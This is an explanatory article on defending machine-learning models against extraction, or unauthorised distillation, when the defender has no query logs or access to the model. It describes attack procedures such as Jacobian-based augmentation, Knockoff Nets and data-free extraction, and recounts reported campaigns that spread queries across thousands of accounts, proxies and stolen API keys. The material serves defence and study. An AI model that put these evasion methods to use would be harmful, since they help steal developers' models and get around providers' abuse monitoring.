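# Defending a model against extraction without query logs or knowledge of the model

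## What model extraction is and what these defences do without

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model through its answers. A company trains a model, keeps its internals secret and sells access through an API, an interface that takes an input and returns an output, often for a fee per query. An attacker queries the API like any other customer and trains a second model on the answers. The model under attack is the *victim model*, the copy is the *surrogate*, and the number of queries the attacker sends is the *query budget*. These terms vary between papers. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) surveyed more than 100 papers in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* and found the surrogate also called a "knockoff", "student" or "clone".

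Extraction of language models is usually called unauthorised distillation. Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, and developers routinely do it with their own models to make cheaper versions. It becomes extraction when an outsider does it without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to its competitors DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

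Most defences rely on a *query log*, a stored record of earlier queries that the provider usually keeps for each account, or on access to the victim model. Some are described as needing neither. The strength of that claim depends on exactly what the defender does without, and the phrases "no history" and "no assumptions about the model" are used for several different restrictions.

### Copying a review classifier

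Suppose a firm sells a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, and an attacker wants the same classifier without the cost of building it. The attack follows a general procedure that Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, set out for neural networks:

1. The attacker gathers some unlabelled reviews and sends them to the API.
2. The API returns an answer for each. The attacker now has a labelled training set.
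3. The attacker picks an architecture and trains a surrogate on that set.
4. With the surrogate's help the attacker makes new queries, for instance by altering reviews it has already labelled, sends them, adds the answers to the set and retrains.
5. The attacker repeats the previous step until the query budget runs out.

The attacker does not need to know the victim's exact architecture. Juuti and colleagues found that a surrogate of similar or greater complexity matched the victim's predictions well. In their tests on handwritten digits, an attacker who started with ten natural images per class and sent about 100,000 queries trained a surrogate that gave the same answer as the victim on 97.9% of test images. These tests, from 2018, used small image classifiers, so the query count is a poor guide to how many queries a modern language model would take.

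The answers don't need to be detailed either. An API may return a bare label, a probability for each class, or an explanation of the prediction as well. Juuti and colleagues found that returning probabilities instead of bare labels had almost no effect on how well the surrogate matched the victim, so defences that blur the probabilities may offer little protection.

Success has two main measures, which Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separated. *Task accuracy* is the fraction of test inputs on which the surrogate gives the correct answer. *Agreement* with the victim, which many papers call fidelity, is the fraction on which it gives the victim's answer. For N test inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, victim f and surrogate g:

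accuracy = (number of inputs where g(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / N

agreement = (number of inputs where g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)) / N

A surrogate's accuracy and its agreement with the victim can differ when the victim makes mistakes. Suppose the victim labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly. A surrogate that copies all of the victim's answers, including the errors, has 100% agreement and 90% accuracy, while one that labels every review correctly has 100% accuracy and 90% agreement. A thief who wants a product cares about accuracy, but an attacker who wants a model to practise on cares about agreement, because inputs crafted to fool a faithful surrogate are more likely to fool the victim as well.

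Real attacks often fall well short of either ideal. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, ran a published attack called MeaeQ against a film-review classifier and got a surrogate with 76.4% accuracy and 78.3% agreement. Guessing would score about 50% on a two-way task like this, so the surrogate is a partial copy.

Neither measure applies easily to a chatbot, because two good answers rarely match word for word. Providers may instead measure how much data the attacker collects. Anthropic estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The amount of data harvested is only loosely linked to the quality of the copy, though, because attackers also learn to get more from each query. Jagielski and colleagues reported attacks on image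 classifiers that were 16 times more query-efficient than earlier ones. An improvement of that size would more than make up for a 90% cut in data.

### Where the queries come from

The queries an attacker sends largely determine what a defender can notice. Queries that resemble the data the model was built for are *in-distribution*, and all others are *out-of-distribution*. *SAME* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts attacks into three groups by the source of their queries.

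Natural data is existing material that the attacker samples, usually from a public dataset. To attack the review classifier, the attacker could use reviews from another website or sentences from Wikipedia. The Knockoff Nets attack picks images from a public collection and uses reinforcement learning to adjust its picks based on how much earlier queries helped. Natural queries may be in-distribution or far from it, depending on how well the attacker's collection matches the task.

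An attacker with only a few real examples can make more by altering them. The standard method, Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, uses the surrogate's gradients to find the small change to an input that would most weaken its current label. The attacker moves the input one step in that direction and queries the victim for a label. Each round doubles the set of examples. The altered inputs tend to fall near the boundary between classes, where the victim's labels are most informative, and they stay close to real data, which makes them hard to detect individually.

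Attackers who have no examples at all use synthetic data. In data-free model extraction, a generator produces inputs from noise and improves them by using the victim's answers to estimate which changes would make them more useful for training the surrogate. These inputs look nothing like the images an image classifier is built to handle, and the attack generally performs worse because it lacks real data.

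Language models complicate this picture because a synthetic prompt can read like any customer's request. Anthropic gives an approximate example from its own traffic, in which the prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such prompt is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations across hundreds of coordinated accounts stand out. A defender who looks only at single prompts would therefore have little evidence of extraction.

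Most of the evidence, though, comes from images. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) gathered 97 papers that introduce methods for stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of which attack image classifiers. A detector's success against noise-like images is not evidence that it would work on text.

### What "no history" can mean

Three different conditions go by this name.

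- *No log per user.* The defender cannot look up what an account asked yesterday. A defence that keeps nothing about a user's earlier queries is a *stateless defence*.
- *No stored benign reference set.* A *benign reference set* is a stored sample of ordinary queries with which a detector compares current traffic. It need not record who sent them. It is still old customer text on a disk, and a provider whose contracts forbid keeping query text may be unable to have one.
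- *No memory beyond one query.* This is the strictest condition. It rules out holding even the current queries long enough to compare them with each other. A *traffic window*, a batch of queries that arrive together and that the detector judges as a group, whoever sent them, already breaks it.

A defence can be stateless and still fail the other two conditions. For example, the detector of Liu and colleagues needs no record of any user, but it does need a benign reference set, which it compares with a window of queries using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). By default, it collects 1,500 queries before it produces a result.

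### What "no assumptions about the victim" can mean

Here the list is longer.

- *No weights or activations.* The defender cannot read the model's parameters or the intermediate values that it computes for an input.
- *No known architecture.* The defender cannot build a model of the same design.
- *No training data.* The defender has no access to the examples from which the victim learned.
- *No control of training.* The defender takes the victim as it comes and cannot retrain it.
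- *No output probabilities.* The defender sees the query and perhaps the final label or text, but no scores behind it.

A *model-independent defence* works without access to the model's weights, activations or architecture, and without control over its training. It may still need training data or output probabilities, which are worth checking separately because a company that hosts someone else's model may see every output probability but none of the training data.

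The term "black-box" does not reliably indicate what a defence does without, because it normally describes the attacker. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a black-box attack as one without knowledge of the target's internal structure. In a paper on defence, the term may mean only that the defender does not inspect the weights.

The table compares four designs on the eight conditions, and a "yes" means the design needs that condition. SAME scores each query by how badly a neural network reconstructs it. PRADA keeps each client's queries and tests whether the distances between them look natural. The third design adds noise to the probabilities in every answer, regardless of who sent the query.

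| What the defence needs | Per-query score (SAME) | Window test (MMD detector) | Change to all answers (noise on probabilities) | Per-user log detector (PRADA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log per user | no | no | no | yes |
| Benign reference set while running | no | yes | no | no |
| Memory beyond one query | no | yes, one window | no | yes |
| Weights or activations | no | no | no | no |
| Known architecture | yes | no | no | no |
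| Training data | yes | no | no | no |
| Control of training | no | no | no | no |
| Output probabilities | yes | no | yes | no, only the predicted class |

Any detector also needs some ordinary traffic once to set its alarm threshold, but the second row covers only a sample that the detector consults while it runs.

Every method in the table has at least one of the listed requirements, and few other published methods would avoid them all. Xie and colleagues claim that SAME needs no query history, white-box access to the victim, auxiliary out-of-distribution data or intervention in training. Even if that is true, many defenders may be unable to use it, because it learns to reconstruct from the victim's own training set and compares the victim's predictions with those of a second model of the same architecture. Juuti and colleagues write that PRADA makes no assumptions about the model or its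 training data. The table largely supports this claim, since PRADA's requirements all concern the query log.

This pattern arises because a detector can't call a query suspicious without some idea of what a normal one looks like. It has to get that idea from the user's earlier queries, a sample of other people's queries, or the model's training data. SAME can drop the reference set because it uses the training data instead. A fixed filter on the text of a single prompt could in principle meet all eight conditions, but it would have to flag the data-analyst prompt without flagging legitimate prompts from data analysts.

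A defence that changes every answer does not need to tell attackers from customers, and it comes closest to working without query logs or knowledge of the model. But according to *D-ADD* (2025), changing the probabilities while preserving the top class offers almost no protection against attacks that use only labels, because the attacker can keep the most probable class and discard the rest.

The eight conditions also do not cover what a defence assumes about the attacker, which may be a lot even when it assumes little about the victim. PRADA relies on attackers mixing natural and synthetic queries. *D-ADD* describes it as unsuitable against Knockoff Nets, which sends only natural images. An *adaptive attacker*, who knows which defence is in place and changes the attack to suit, will look for such assumptions.

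### Counting catches and false alarms

A detector gives each query or window a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Its *true positive rate* is the fraction of attacks it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the fraction of ordinary queries or windows it flags.

Suppose four attack windows score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and five ordinary windows score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.55, the detector flags three of the four attacks and one of the five ordinary windows, so its true positive rate is 75% and its false positive rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches every attack but doubles the false positive rate to 40%.

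AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary item, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of an attack and an ordinary window. The attack scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/20 = 0.85.

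The false positive rate at a stated true positive rate is usually more useful than AUROC, because a detector with a high AUROC can still be unusable. In one test on handwritten digits, SAME reached an AUROC of 93.3%, but at the threshold that caught 95% of attack queries it also flagged 27.4% of ordinary ones. A paid service could not turn away that many of its customers' requests.

For windows, a true positive rate also means little without the *attacker share*, the fraction of queries in the window that belong to the attack. Liu and colleagues tested shares from 5% to 100%, and attacks are much harder to detect when the share is small.

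The number of false alarms also depends on whether the false positive rate is measured per query or per window of queries. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic's figure of below 0.1% for its own safeguards. On a service with a million ordinary queries a day, a rate of 0.1% per query would wrongly flag 1,000 queries daily. The same rate per window of 1,500 queries would produce about two false alarms every three days, each covering 1,500 queries.

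## Deciding whether to work without query logs and model access

Some operators cannot keep a query log or inspect the model they protect. Others could do both but doubt it is worth the trouble. Their main reasons are privacy terms, attacks spread over many accounts, models that belong to someone else, and the work of keeping a defence up to date. These are better reasons for working without model access than for working without logs, and an operator can give up one and keep the other.

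### What retention terms allow

Under *zero data retention*, a provider agrees not to store a customer's prompts or the model's responses. OpenAI and Anthropic grant this only to approved customers and with exceptions, so it does not entirely rule out query logs.

According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company by default logs all API use to monitor for abuse and keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or protection from harm requires it. The logs may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs. Customers can apply to have their content left out, but OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and reporting, according to its *Our commitment to zero data retention*.

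Anthropic's exceptions are broader. Under zero retention, the company does not store prompts or responses "at rest" after the API has responded, according to its *API and data retention*. But its *I need to be HIPAA compliant can I use Claude* adds that the company may still store them to comply with the law or combat misuse, and that it keeps the results of its safety classifiers regardless.

An operator with terms like Anthropic's could therefore do more than "zero retention" suggests. It could score each query for signs of extraction, delete the text and keep a running tally of scores for each account. The tally would be a minimal query log, so the defence would no longer be stateless, but no customer text would remain on disk. The words "at rest" also seem to allow a detector that holds a window of traffic in memory and then discards it, though an operator should have a lawyer confirm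 that reading before relying on it.

Anthropic has moved towards keeping more data for its most capable models. Its *Covered Models* page sets a default minimum retention of 30 days for these models on every platform that offers them, including other companies' clouds. The company argues that some misuse can be detected only by looking across many requests. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. Anthropic's examples concern jailbreaks, espionage and data extortion, but the argument applies equally to model extraction.

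Customers objected to the rule. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that enterprises found it hard to use the models with sensitive information. The headline overstates the change because 30 days was still the default in November 2026, and zero retention was available only to eligible customers, for a limited time, when they used the Fable models for internal business applications. Anthropic plans to replace this option with a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control. Its real-time classifiers still run on all traffic, including zero-retention traffic. For zero-retention customers, the provider can check each request as it arrives but can do little else.

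Zero retention may also attract attackers. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic lists abuse of zero retention among the ways that state-linked biology researchers get around access controls. The company also reports that distillers often use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. A stolen key might carry its owner's zero-retention terms, leaving the provider with no stored text from the attacker's traffic.

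Data-protection law restricts query logging less than operators may assume. The storage-limitation rule in Article 5(1)(e) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation allows an organisation to keep identifiable personal data only for as long as its purpose requires, but sets no fixed number of days. An operator who can explain why detecting extraction takes 30 days of queries has a much stronger case than one who keeps everything because it might prove useful.

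The same rule can apply to a benign reference set. Removing the senders' names may not make the set anonymous, because the prompts themselves often contain personal data. Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people in conversations that other laboratories had fed into Claude.

### Attacks spread over many accounts

Detectors such as PRADA judge each client separately. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) found that this approach failed once an attacker spread queries across many clients. Xie and colleagues treat this weakness as a reason to judge each query on its own.

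Reports from model providers suggest that real attackers already work this way. Of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026, it attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. By September it had reported campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since that first disclosure, and some of these campaigns were far larger. The table shows the campaigns for which Anthropic gave the number of both accounts and exchanges. The figures for Alibaba in April to June come from Anthropic's letter to US lawmakers, as reported by Lawfare, and the others come from Anthropic's September report. The last column is a rough average calculated from the others.

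| Campaign, as attributed by Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | over 25,000 | 28.8 million | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | one day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | 860 |
| Zhipu, one pipeline | ten days in June | 273 | 770,609 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 13 |
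| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 6 |

Anthropic's total for Alibaba from May to July is over 151 million exchanges. That period overlaps with the one in the letter, so adding the two figures could count some exchanges twice.

A limit on each account's volume might have caught Alibaba's accounts at their peak. It probably would not have caught Moonshot's, because many ordinary developers send more than six requests a day. Banning individual accounts did not stop Alibaba either. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

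Other American companies have published less detail. Google reported an attack that involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others of "obfuscated" distillation in a February memo to a House of Representatives committee, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). The article gives no counts for that activity.

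All these figures are the companies' own claims, and Anthropic has an interest beyond its own losses because it supports export controls on chips and cites the campaigns as a reason for them. When TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, none of the three laboratories accused in February had responded publicly. China's embassy called similar claims from the White House "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

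In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI backed the general accusation and named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Their advisory may rest partly on the laboratories' own evidence, so it is unclear how much independent support it adds.

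If the reports are broadly right, how Anthropic detected the campaigns matters more to a defender than how large they were. Synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods exposed DeepSeek's accounts. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the campaign harder to recognise as a single operation, but request metadata matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff. Anthropic identified MiniMax from request metadata and infrastructure, and checked the timing against the company's public product plans.

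A stateless defence would have little of this evidence. Anthropic responded to distributed attacks by linking records across accounts, and it now tries to trace suspicious proxy accounts to a specific organisation before it acts. The failure of per-account detection is therefore a reason to use logs differently, and only a weak reason to give them up. However, the evidence comes only from campaigns that Anthropic caught, so it excludes any attackers who left no trace in the metadata.

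Judging queries by their content would not necessarily have worked better. Alibaba's requests contained a fixed instruction that a filter on single prompts could look for. But Moonshot was forwarding requests from its own customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's model. Because these requests came from real users doing real work, a detector for unnatural queries would probably have flagged few of them.

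Some copying involves no suspicious queries. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, who had collected them through intermediary services. A detector on incoming traffic can't stop that, because the people who sent the queries were not trying to copy anything. The provider can only make the answers less useful for training.

### When the model belongs to someone else

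Many companies serve models they did not build. A gateway accepts requests in one format and forwards them to models from several developers. A reseller sells access to another company's model through its own accounts. A cloud host may run the model on its own machines without the right to inspect or change it. A gateway or reseller cannot use a defence that reads activations or retrains the model, and a cloud host may breach its contract by using one. All three can usually see the text of the query and the answer.

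This is the clearest case for a model-independent defence, but not a strong case for a stateless one, because these companies often know more about the people sending queries than the model's developer does. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, third-party aggregators automatically obscure user metadata when they forward requests, so the developer may see only one busy account even though the aggregator could tell its users apart.

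In one of Anthropic's biology cases, an account used to draft a grant application for virus research turned out to be a reseller's relay. Its more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A per-account detector would have treated all those messages as the behaviour of one client. The other customers' queries could dilute an extraction attack by one customer, or an honest customer could be blamed for someone else's attack.

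The developer at the far end of such a relay loses little by using a detector that examines a window of traffic without considering identity, because the identities the developer receives are unreliable. The gateway would discard good evidence by using the same detector, even if it saw the same queries.

A company other than the model's owner may also hold the retained text. According to Anthropic, when a customer uses a Covered Model through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the retained data stays in the cloud company's environment. A developer that plans to search query logs for signs of extraction needs to find out which logs it can access.

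A developer also cannot assume that an intermediary wants to help. The developer bears most of the loss from a stolen model, while the intermediary earns money from the attacker's queries until someone complains. Some intermediaries are part of the attack. Anthropic says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, probably to collect the exchanges for training.

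### The cost of upkeep

A defence fitted to one model's predictions, such as SAME, would have to be refitted for each new release, with a separate copy for each version still on sale. Anthropic added new Covered Models on 9 June, 31 August and 9 November 2026, 83 and 70 days apart. The older models stayed in service, so in November customers could choose between Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

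A delay in refitting would leave the newest model exposed when attackers want it most. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Uneven protection can also push attackers towards older models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to extract cyber skills from Fable and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Those safeguards were against cyber misuse, but attackers have the same reason to look for the model with the weakest extraction detectors.

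A model-independent defence can cover every model behind an endpoint on the day of its release, but it still needs maintenance. People bring new kinds of work to a new model, so honest customers may look unusual against a benign reference set from last quarter. An operator has to refresh the reference set and check the alarm threshold, which is usually less work than refitting a neural network but easy to forget.

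Saving storage is a weaker argument for going stateless. A service that handles ten million exchanges a day, each about 2,000 tokens long, would produce about 2.4 terabytes of text in thirty days at roughly four bytes per token. That fits on a single hard drive. Long sessions with AI agents, at 100,000 tokens each, would raise the total to 120 terabytes, which is noticeable but manageable for a business of that size.

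Protecting the stored text takes more effort than storing it. For the data it retains, Anthropic describes a small group of approved reviewers, a tamper-proof record of every access, automatic deletion after 30 days and optional encryption keys that the customer controls. A small operator without a security team may reasonably decide not to hold the text at all.

Speed matters too. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments*, write that cloud defences must not add unacceptable delay or make answers worse for legitimate users. A detector that blocks single queries has to finish before the answer goes out. A window test can run alongside the model without delaying answers, but it gives a result only once the window is full. With the 1,500-query window that Liu and colleagues use by default, a service with a million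 queries a day waits about two minutes for a result, while one with a thousand queries a day waits a day and a half, by which time a small attack could be over.

### Operators that already keep logs

A stateless design offers much less to an operator that already keeps prompts and responses to detect abuse. The operator has already paid for the storage and accepted the privacy risk, so giving up the history would save little. It would also leave the operator unable to link accounts that belong to the same campaign.

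A billing system that stores no text is still useful because it typically records which account made each request, when, and how many tokens it used. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend monitoring for signs that include high usage relative to the price of a subscription, new accounts that immediately run at their maximum, and throughput on the scale of a large enterprise. An operator can check for all of these in billing records without reading prompts, and probably without breaking a promise not to retain content.

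Such an operator might still add a stateless detector for traffic that its logs cover poorly, such as queries from zero-retention customers, new accounts, and gateways whose users it cannot tell apart. It should judge the detector by the extraction attempts it catches that log analysis would miss. A detector with a high detection rate may add little if it mostly flags accounts that already look suspicious from their billing records.

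### Questions to answer before choosing

- What exactly do the contracts forbid? A ban on storing text at rest may permit a window held in memory or a tally of scores, while a ban on keeping anything derived from a prompt rules out the tally.
- Which records already exist for billing, security or abuse monitoring, who can reach them, and how long do they last?
- How often does one account stand for one user? If most traffic comes through gateways, a per-account history will tell the operator little.
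- What can the operator see of the model? Output probabilities, training data and weights each make different defences possible, and a host may lose access to any of them when the developer releases a new version.
- How many models must the defence cover, and how soon after a release must it work?
- How much traffic arrives in an hour? A quiet service may wait too long for a window to fill.
- What would a thief want from this model, and could they buy it as saved transcripts from someone else?
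- What will the operator do when an alarm sounds? Without any record of who sent the queries, it can refuse or alter answers while the traffic is arriving, but it will not know which accounts to ban afterwards.

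## Scoring each query on its own

A detector that keeps no history can score each query by how much it differs from ordinary use, and refuse it or alter the answer if the score is too high. An attacker gains nothing by spreading queries over thousands of accounts, because the score doesn't depend on who sent them. But the method works only if extraction queries look unusual individually. Many older attacks on image classifiers use such queries, but most attacks on language models use queries that look ordinary.

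### Why an extraction query might stand out

Attackers rarely have the victim model's training data, so they query the model with other data. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, claimed that all the attacks then known used out-of-distribution queries. Their evidence was the victim's confidence in its predictions. A classifier gives each class a probability, and the largest of these, the *maximum softmax probability*, tends to be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. Their victim classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. It was confident about ordinary test images and less confident about queries from two attacks, Knockoff Nets and Jacobian-based dataset augmentation (JBDA).

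The simplest per-query detector flags any input for which the victim model's prediction has low confidence. It needs only the output probabilities, but it is unreliable because classifiers often assign high confidence to inputs unlike their training data. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, tested it on queries that the Knockoff Nets extraction attack drew from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary images, the detector caught 77% of the queries sent to a traffic-sign classifier and 33% of those sent to a CIFAR-10 classifier. It caught only 5% of those sent to a classifier of retina scans, no better than random flagging, even though ImageNet photographs look nothing like retina scans.

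### Detectors trained on sample outliers

An obvious remedy is to show the detector some strange inputs in advance. *Outlier exposure* does this during the victim's own training. The victim learns the right labels for its real training data, and for a separate set of outliers it learns to spread its probability evenly over all classes. The training loss is

L(f(x), y) + λ · L(f(x′), U)

where x is a training image with label y, x′ is an outlier, U is the even spread and λ sets how much the outliers count. Kariyappa and Qureshi built this into a defence that sends wrong answers whenever the retrained victim is unsure. They reported that it cut the surrogate's accuracy by up to 40% and cost ordinary users less than 0.5%.

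An *ensemble of diverse models* replaces the victim with several models trained to agree on real data and disagree on outliers. According to *Isolation and Induction* (2023), this disagreement makes the victim's behaviour hard to steal. It can also serve as a detection score, where a query that causes more disagreement is more suspicious. Both this design and outlier exposure require control of the victim's training.

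Atli and colleagues' detector is a separate filter placed in front of the victim model, which stays unchanged. They froze a large pretrained image network, added one new layer, and trained that layer to distinguish the victim's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. This training takes minutes on an ordinary processor. It requires the victim's training data but not its weights, architecture or outputs. The table shows the filter's results on Knockoff Nets queries drawn from ImageNet photographs that were not used to train it.

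| What the victim classifies | Attack queries caught | Ordinary images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 99% | 1% |
| Retina scans | 99% | 1% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 96% | 4% |
| Bird species | 93% | 7% |
| Everyday objects in 256 categories (Caltech) | 63% | 44% |

The filter nearly fails on Caltech because Caltech's photographs resemble ImageNet's, and 42% of Caltech's category names also appear in ImageNet. Atli and colleagues concluded that the method suits models with a specific task. A general-purpose chatbot is at the other extreme, since almost any text falls within its task.

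The results may also overstate how well the filter works. The researchers enlarged the tiny traffic-sign and CIFAR-10 images to match the size of the ImageNet photographs. Enlarged images are blurry, so the filter may partly have learned to tell blurry images from sharp ones. An attacker could remove that clue by shrinking the photographs and enlarging them again before sending them.

All these detectors rely on a guess about what attackers will send. Xie and colleagues tested what happens when the guess is poor. The victim model classified handwritten digits from MNIST, and the sample outliers were handwritten Japanese characters. Outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 100% against synthetic queries made from noise and 91.78% against Knockoff Nets, which sent digits from another collection. Against JBDA, which sends slightly altered real digits, its AUROC was only 58.70%, so training on Japanese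 characters apparently did little to help the model detect altered digits.

### How SAME scores a query

Xie and colleagues instead proposed SAME, a detector that learns what ordinary images look like without using sample outliers. It then measures how poorly each query matches those images.

The defender prepares it in three steps:

1. Train a *masked autoencoder* on the victim's training images. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from the code. The masked kind hides part of the image first, so it has to fill the gaps from what it has learned about typical images.
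2. Pass every training image through the autoencoder to get a rebuilt copy.
3. Train an *auxiliary model*, with the same architecture as the victim, on the rebuilt copies. Its predictions should match those the victim makes from the originals.

When a query x arrives, the autoencoder produces a rebuilt version x̂. The victim F_V makes a prediction from x, and the auxiliary model F_aux makes one from x̂. The score is

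S(x) = a·‖x − x̂‖² + (1 − a)·‖F_V(x) − F_aux(x̂)‖²

The double bars with the small 2 mean "square each difference and add them up". In the score, the reconstruction term compares the two images, and the disagreement term compares the two predictions. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them.

The reconstruction term detects images unlike those the autoencoder was trained on. An autoencoder trained only on digits fills in the missing parts of a photograph badly, so x̂ is far from x. Training the autoencoder for longer increased the difference in this term between ordinary images and queries from Knockoff Nets or the data-free attack.

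The autoencoder does not catch JBDA. JBDA's queries start as real images and change only slightly, so the autoencoder rebuilds them about as well as untouched ones. Longer training improved the reconstruction of both equally, so it did not help tell them apart.

The disagreement term is meant to detect these altered images. JBDA makes changes that are hard to see but strongly affect a classifier's predictions. The victim model receives the altered image in full. Rebuilding the image probably smooths away some of the changes, so the auxiliary model works from something closer to the original. The two models therefore tend to give different predictions on these images, whereas they tend to agree on other queries.

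### A worked example

Suppose the images have four pixels, the victim model sorts them into two classes, a is 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 0.1. All the numbers here are invented.

An attacker alters a real image and sends x = (0.8, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3). The autoencoder rebuilds it as x̂ = (0.8, 0.1, 0.8, 0.3). Two pixels differ by 0.1, so the reconstruction term before weighting is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The victim gives the classes probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the auxiliary model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Both probabilities differ by 0.5, so the disagreement is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The score is

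S(x) = 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.26

which is above the threshold. The table compares this query with an ordinary image and an unrelated photograph.

| Query | Reconstruction error | Disagreement | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | no |
| Unrelated photograph | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.225 | yes |
| Slightly altered real image | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.26 | yes |

If a were 1, only the reconstruction error would count, and the altered image would score the same as the ordinary one. If a were 0, the photograph would get through.

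Choosing a is harder in practice than it looks here. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so its reconstruction error can grow large, while the squared difference between two sets of probabilities cannot exceed 2. Unless a is small, the reconstruction term may far outweigh the disagreement. A defender with no examples of attacks has no obvious way to find the right value.

### How well SAME detected attacks

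Xie and colleagues tested SAME on two victim models, a three-layer network for MNIST and the larger ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. They attacked each model with Knockoff Nets using queries from a similar public collection, JBDA starting from 200 real images, and data-free model extraction. They compared SAME with outlier exposure and the ensemble of diverse models. Both of these methods learned from sample outliers, which were Japanese characters for MNIST and a reduced version of ImageNet for CIFAR-10.

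The table gives results for 1,000 queries on MNIST and 6,000 on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the share of ordinary queries that SAME wrongly flagged at the threshold that caught 95% of attack queries.

| Victim and attack | Outlier exposure, AUROC | Ensemble, AUROC | SAME, AUROC | SAME, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, JBDA | 58.70% | 66.06% | 93.30% | 27.40% |
| MNIST, Knockoff Nets | 91.78% | 86.01% | 99.37% | 1.30% |
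| MNIST, data-free | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, JBDA | 74.53% | 73.59% | 80.89% | 56.68% |
| CIFAR-10, Knockoff Nets | 77.38% | 71.72% | 84.03% | 43.98% |
| CIFAR-10, data-free | 74.02% | 80.35% | 97.64% | 12.52% |

These figures come from the tables in the SAME paper. Its text gives higher AUROCs for SAME on CIFAR-10, 92.53% against Knockoff Nets and 100.00% against the data-free attack. The tables are more credible, because an AUROC of 100% would mean no false positives at the 95% threshold, yet the same table row lists 12.52%. The figures for the two rival methods against Knockoff Nets are the same in the text and the table.

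SAME did at least as well as its rivals in all six cases, and its lead over outlier exposure was largest against JBDA on MNIST. But it did much worse on small photographs than on digits. To catch 95% of the Knockoff Nets queries on CIFAR-10, an operator would have to flag 44% of ordinary queries, and catching the same share of JBDA queries would mean flagging more than half. A real service would need a threshold that flags far fewer ordinary queries, and it would then miss many more attacks. Full-size photographs might be even harder.

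A longer attack does not make detection easier for SAME. With 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10, its AUROCs were 80.66%, 83.84% and 98.21%, almost the same as with 6,000. This is as one would expect, because SAME scores each query without using evidence from earlier ones.

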